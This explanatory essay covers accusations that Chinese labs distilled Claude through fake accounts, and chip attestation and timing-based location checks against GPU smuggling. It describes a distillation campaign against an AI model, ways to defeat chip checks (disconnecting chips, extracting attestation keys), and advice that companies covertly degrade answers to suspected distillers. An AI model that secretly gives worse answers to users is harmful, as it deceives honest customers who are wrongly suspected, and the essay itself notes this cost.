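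Anthropic acknowledged that companies commonly and legitimately use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. It objected to the fake accounts and to the breach of its terms, which exclude users in China. It based its attributions on IP addresses, payment patterns and request metadata, some of which it said matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It wrote that it was making "the evidence available", but it published only a description of the evidence and one approximate example of a prompt, not the records.

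In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of distilling its models, in a letter seen by Reuters. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) quotes Anthropic as calling this the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) was published. That article quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese technology. Anthropic later accused SenseTime as well.

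In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven laboratories and gave much more detail, including these counts:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
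| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Anthropic said that SenseTime had bought transcripts from data vendors and that MiniMax had set up a shell company to resell access to American models, but it gave no counts for either. It again published no raw logs, and it reported no test of the accused companies' models. The counts it did give are evidence of heavy use, but they don't measure how much the resulting models benefited.

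Anthropic has understandable reasons for withholding the logs. It says they contain names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people, and publishing the signals it uses to recognise distillers would help distillers hide. An independent examiner could still inspect a sample in confidence. The training data held by the accused would be even better evidence, since inspecting it would show whether it contains Claude's answers, but none of them is known to have offered it for inspection.

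Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. A fingerprint test of such a service could match Claude perfectly even though nobody had copied any weights, because a match through a chat service shows which model wrote the answer but not whose computer that model runs on.

The most public dispute was over Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that in July the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of stealing American technology through covert distillation. Several AI experts objected that the government had shown no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, pointed out that Anthropic's Fable 5 had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and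 joked, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." The timing is a good answer to the claim that K3 as a whole came from Fable, but it doesn't exclude a short final round of training on Fable's answers, or earlier training on other Claude models.

The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the claim on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named six companies and said that Moonshot had used "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. Anthropic's September report offers little support for this. It describes the campaigns as aimed at its Opus models and says that most of the requests Moonshot relayed in one ten-day period went to Opus. The agencies may have had other sources, but their report doesn't include any of the traffic behind its claims.

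Even so, the details the agencies published let readers check part of their account. They say DeepSeek copied several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and long after R1's release in January. The discrepancy may only be careless drafting, and it doesn't clear DeepSeek, but it is a reason to want the underlying records.

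China's government replied the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures. According to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning also rejected the accusations but said she had not read the specific reports. The commerce ministry has a fair point that the technique is common, but that doesn't answer the allegations about fake accounts and stolen payment cards.

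A watermark trace could have added evidence that outsiders might check, but Anthropic announced its text watermark only in August, a month after K3's release. Future student models may carry traces of the watermark. The American agencies also advise companies to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers to make those answers less useful for training. A customer whom a company wrongly suspects will get worse answers without knowing why.

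## Compute attestation and chip location checks

The disputes over Chinese laboratories' distillation of American models are related to another over the chips those laboratories use. The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers get around this by buying the chips through companies in other countries. Nvidia designs most of these chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

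A manufacturer can make its chips traceable after sale by having each one prove its identity and by timing how quickly it responds. Neither method has to be secret. But the chips also have to be acceptable to buyers and governments that suspect them of having other functions.

### How a chip proves what it is

Attestation uses a digital signature whose private key is inside the chip. A typical design works as follows:

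1. At the factory, the chip receives a private key that should never leave it. The manufacturer signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it measures its software by computing a hash of each program before running it.
3. The verifier, who may be the manufacturer, a customer or a regulator, sends the chip a challenge, which is a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs the challenge together with its measurement and sends back the result.
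5. The verifier uses the public key to check the signature, confirms that the reply contains the right challenge, and compares the measurement with a list of approved ones.

The chip can combine the hashes of several programs into one measurement. It starts with a fixed value and updates it for each program:

new value = hash(old value, program).

The final value therefore depends on every program and the order in which they load. The chain begins with a small program that the manufacturer builds permanently into the chip. Everyone has to trust that program, because nothing measures it.

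The challenge stops a smuggler from reusing a reply recorded from an honest chip. If the challenge is 128 bits long, a smuggler with a million recorded replies has about a 1 in 3.4 × 10³² chance that one of them matches the next challenge.

Nvidia offers attestation through a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. According to Nvidia's technical description, the service can confirm that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. It monitors three generations of chips, but attestation works only on the newest two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. That leaves out Hopper chips such as the H100 and the less powerful H20, which was made for China.

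A valid reply shows only that the chip loaded the approved software, not that the software is safe or reports accurately. An attacker may also exploit a flaw in that software after the chip has measured it. The more basic weakness is that the chip's holder can spend as long as they like trying to break its security. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from commercial processors in their possession, and an ordinary computer with such a key can impersonate the chip. The manufacturer can stop accepting the key, but only if it learns of the theft.

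A smuggler may not need to attack the chip, since they can leave the monitoring software off. The seller then has to look for chips that don't respond. If a customer bought 1,000 chips and only 940 respond, the other 60 could be broken, in storage or in another country, and somebody has to visit the data centre to find out.

### What response time reveals about location

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies 10 milliseconds after a server sends the challenge, the signals have covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back. The chip is therefore at most about 1,000 kilometres away. In general,

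maximum distance = speed × response time / 2.

A server in Singapore could use response times to rule out that a chip is in China. The island province of Hainan is over 1,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there could not answer through fibre within 10 milliseconds. Radio signals are faster, at almost 300,000 kilometres per second, but a chip answering by radio in that time would still have to be within 1,500 kilometres.

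The check can't prove that a chip is far away. Cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to compute its reply, so even a nearby chip may answer slowly. A slow answer is a reason to try again or use a closer server, but it doesn't show that someone has smuggled the chip.

Chips near a border are harder to check. Hanoi is roughly 140 kilometres from China, so a server there would have to receive a chip's reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in China. Computing a signature may take longer than that. Designers can have the chip answer the timed challenge with a quicker calculation and send the signature afterwards.

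Several servers give a better estimate than one. A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds and to one in Kuala Lumpur within 2 must be within 300 kilometres of the first and 200 of the second. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel that distance and back. This accuracy is enough to identify the country in most cases, but not the building.

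Smugglers gain nothing by having a computer in Singapore pass the challenge on to a chip in Shanghai, because the extra journey makes the reply slower. They can fool the location check only if the computer in Singapore can sign the reply itself with the chip's private key. That key must therefore stay secret, but the servers' locations and the timing rules can be public.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, argues that locating a chip by timing its replies protects privacy and doesn't enable government surveillance. That is plausible if the check reports only whether the chip could be in a banned country. But a monitoring service can collect much more. The software that Nvidia announced in December 2025 also tracks performance, temperature and power use, which could show a competitor or a foreign government how heavily a company is using its chips.

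### What a rival government would need to inspect

Only the private key has to stay secret permanently. A buyer's government could use the key to forge replies, but it has little interest in learning it. It does have good reason to ask what else the chip can do.

| Part | Does the check need it to be secret? | What a rival government would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Private key | Yes | How the factory creates it, and whether anyone keeps a copy |
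| Challenge | Only until the verifier sends it | Whether the same connection can carry commands |
| Public key and certificate | No | Who can issue and cancel certificates |
| Chip's software | No | Whether the source code matches the approved measurement |
| Chip's circuits | No | Whether they include a hidden way to disable the chip or copy data |
| Location records | No, but customers may want privacy | What the service stores and who can see it |

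Manufacturers keep circuits and software private mainly to protect their business, but they could show both to a foreign government in confidence. From 2010, for example, the Chinese company Huawei let a British centre examine the source code of its network equipment. The centre's oversight board reported in 2018 that it could give only limited assurance, partly because examiners couldn't confirm that the code they had read was the code running in the equipment. Inspectors therefore need to build the software themselves and compare its hash with the measurement in the product.

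Circuits are harder to compare. An inspector can take a chip apart and photograph its layers, but this destroys the chip and gives no direct information about the others. If one chip in 100 has a hidden circuit, inspectors who examine 300 randomly chosen chips will miss it only about 5 percent of the time, provided they can recognise it. At $30,000 a chip, that sample would cost $9 million. Recognising the circuit may be the bigger problem, because Nvidia's Blackwell processors have about 208 billion transistors.

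### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

In May 2025, US Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced the Chip Security Act. Shortly before that, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) described the plan as a way to verify where AI chips are after they are sold.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, reacted before Congress had acted on the bill. On 31 July 2025 it summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors (hidden ways to gain access) in the H20. The Trump administration had allowed sales of the chip to resume about two weeks earlier. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, reports that the regulator cited the American lawmakers' call for tracking and unnamed American experts, who had supposedly described Nvidia's technology for locating and remotely disabling chips as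 mature.

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the statement, which describes no test of an H20 and no specific fault. A summons is usually not a penalty under Chinese law, but Geopolitechs notes that it could lead to a formal security review. The American memory maker Micron failed such a review in 2023 and lost customers in China. By 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). China also wants its companies to buy domestic chips, so security may not have been the only motive.

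Nvidia immediately denied that its chips had back doors. In August it published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which also opposes proposals to require hardware that could disable a chip remotely. The post distinguishes such controls from optional software that customers install "with the user's knowledge and consent". The distinction is sound, but the post includes no technical evidence that would let outsiders check the denial.

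Four months later, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that Nvidia had built such software and demonstrated it privately. The software would be optional and would use the chips' confidential computing features, which isolate programs and data from the rest of the machine. PC Gamer adds that it would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia stressed that customers would install the software themselves and that it was not a hidden function, according to Tom's Hardware.

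The new software is consistent with the earlier denial, because a program that a customer knowingly installs is not a back door. It shows that the regulator was right to think location checks were technically possible, at least on newer chips. None of this is evidence that the H20 could secretly report its location or that anyone could switch the chip off.

The software later became Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia offers it free and as an open-source project. Customers can therefore examine the code that runs on their own computers to find out what it sends to Nvidia, but this doesn't let them examine the underlying circuits.

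On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out computing power for AI) outside the United States to use the tool. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data centre chips, and customers could use it to verify their chips' identity and location for US government audits. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no start date. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, Bloomberg's reporters saw the wider package as a change from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

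A neocloud in Malaysia will still know about the software, but it will now have to accept it to keep buying chips. Some companies may find this a reasonable trade. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the computer supplier International Computer Concepts, told Martin that the new US rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers in the region, but that he would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. Supporters of the Chip Security Act similarly expect the government to allow more exports if it can check where the chips go.

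### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to Legis1. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's March 2026 text, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has diverted a chip to a prohibited destination. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as an on-site audit, so the bill doesn't necessarily require chips to respond to location checks.

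Rehman objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits, which a company could prepare for by moving evidence elsewhere. Inspectors could announce the rules of an audit but keep its date secret. Random timing would protect an inspection much as a random hiding place protects a LoJack transmitter.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays an interview in which Foster recalled Nvidia representatives telling him, "yeah, of course we can do this." The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm the conversation. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports a demonstration of the timing method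 on H100 chips, though this doesn't show how well the method would withstand organised smugglers.

In early December 2026 the bill was close to passing but not yet law. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker who had to approve the plan. The final text could still differ from the committee's version.

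### Trackers hidden in shipments

American authorities have also traced chips without telling the buyers. The Citizen's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, a Reuters article from August 2025, describes location trackers in selected shipments that investigators thought would probably end up in China. Reuters relied on two people with direct knowledge of the trackers and five others in the supply chain, and couldn't determine how often the authorities used them.

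The trackers were usually in the packaging of servers from companies such as Dell and Super Micro. One shipment in 2024 had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers. Using several trackers makes it more likely that a smuggler will miss one. If a smuggler has a 90 percent chance of finding each tracker and a shipment has three, the chance of missing at least one is about 27 percent.

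US agents have been putting trackers in shipments for decades. In 1985, customs officers with a search warrant intercepted a crate from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and put a tracker in it. Export agents now do this sometimes with a warrant and sometimes with only administrative approval, though a warrant makes the results easier to use in a criminal case.

| | Hidden shipment trackers | Announced location checks |
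|---|---|---|
| Which chips | Selected shipments under investigation | All chips that the rules cover |
| What the buyer knows | Possibly nothing about that shipment | That the check exists and how it works |
| What it locates | The tracker, until someone removes it | The chip, while it answers challenges |
| Main way to defeat it | Search the shipment | Disconnect the chip or steal its key |
| Main objection | Outsiders can't tell how often authorities use it | Honest customers have to take part |

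Hidden trackers intrude on far fewer people, and a judge can examine the reason for each one in advance. They work best when smugglers don't expect them, but some already expected them. Two resellers in China told Reuters that they regularly searched servers for trackers, and an affidavit in an American prosecution quotes a message telling one of the accused to look carefully for one. Trackers can still deter some smugglers who know about them and slow down the rest, but authorities have to keep changing the hiding places.

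Nvidia said it doesn't install secret tracking devices in its products, according to The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025). Its statement is consistent with the report, because the government can put a tracker in a Dell server without Nvidia's help. Chinese buyers may still not be reassured, because hidden trackers inside some servers make it easier to believe that chips have hidden functions, even though a tracker in the packaging is no evidence of this.

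### The Clipper chip

The US government had already asked the public to trust a secret design in April 1993, when it announced the Clipper chip for encrypting telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. Police with legal authority to tap a call could obtain both halves and decrypt the conversation.

The NSA designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and kept it classified. One reason was to stop manufacturers from building phones that used the same strong cipher but left out the police access.

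To reassure the public, the government let five outside cryptography experts examine Skipjack in confidence. In July 1993 they published an interim report, which covered only the cipher, and found no significant risk that someone could break it by a shortcut. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw outside the cipher that let users keep the encryption while preventing the government from decrypting their calls.

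Few people outside government bought Clipper phones, and the plan had effectively failed by 1996. The NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998. Cryptographers soon found attacks on a slightly shortened version of the cipher but no practical attack on the full version, so the five experts appear to have been right about Skipjack.

Clipper shows that a confidential review can reach the correct conclusion and still fail to win trust. Publishing the design may not have saved it, because many critics objected to the government holding the keys at all. Foreign buyers had a particular reason to object, since both agencies that held the keys were American.

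Nvidia's August 2025 post cites the Clipper chip to argue against building controls into AI chips. The comparison is fair for a remote kill switch, which would also give an outside authority power over someone else's device. It is weaker for a location check, because the verifier needs only a public key and gets no access to the owner's data. A secret location check would be closer to Clipper, because owners couldn't confirm that it did nothing else.

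### Open designs for mutual inspection

The United States can enforce its export rules without China's agreement, as long as buyers in other countries accept the checks. But if the two governments agreed to limit large training runs, each would have to rely on reports from hardware in the other's data centres. If one side designed that hardware in secret, the other would suspect spying and worry that the designer could falsify the reports.

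In 2025 James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" to deal with this problem. A separate processor would monitor how an AI chip is used, and a secure enclosure around both would protect against physical tampering. The monitoring system's design would be open source, so governments could inspect a relatively small device while the chipmaker kept most of the AI chip's design private.

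Open security hardware already exists in simpler forms. In 2019 Google and several partners launched OpenTitan, a project to develop a chip that checks a computer's software at startup and stores its cryptographic keys. The project publishes the design so outsiders can look for faults. A buyer still has to confirm that the factory built the chip to the published design and added nothing.

Arms control researchers have tried to make that last step easier. Also in 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University built a radiation detector for inspecting nuclear warheads around the 6502, a processor from 1975. The processor's designers are very unlikely to have planned a back door for a warhead inspection decades later. It also has only a few thousand transistors, so an inspector could examine all of them under a microscope. The 6502 is far too slow to monitor a modern AI chip,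 but the same reasoning favours making the monitoring device as simple as possible and keeping all other functions outside it.

Some engineers would reply that publishing the design helps people tamper with the chip. A published layout shows an attacker where the chip stores its key and where its tamper sensors are. By Swire's reasoning, hiding the design is a weak long-term defence because attackers can buy several devices to practise on, but it could still delay them by months.

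The objection is a good reason not to rely on hiding a sensor. It is less persuasive when a rival government inspects the device, because that government probably has the laboratories to work out a hidden design. Smugglers may not have such laboratories, so publication would help them more. One compromise is to publish the method and give each device a random feature that nobody can easily copy. In the late twentieth century, American weapons laboratories developed seals containing tiny reflective particles for this purpose. Inspectors photograph the random pattern when they attach the seal and compare it on later visits. Someone who opens the enclosure has to reproduce that pattern to avoid detection, and knowing how the seal works helps very little.

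Software updates would need a similar arrangement. If the American manufacturer alone could sign updates, it could send the device new code after Chinese inspectors had approved the old version. The device could instead require signatures from both governments, but then either government could block an urgent repair.
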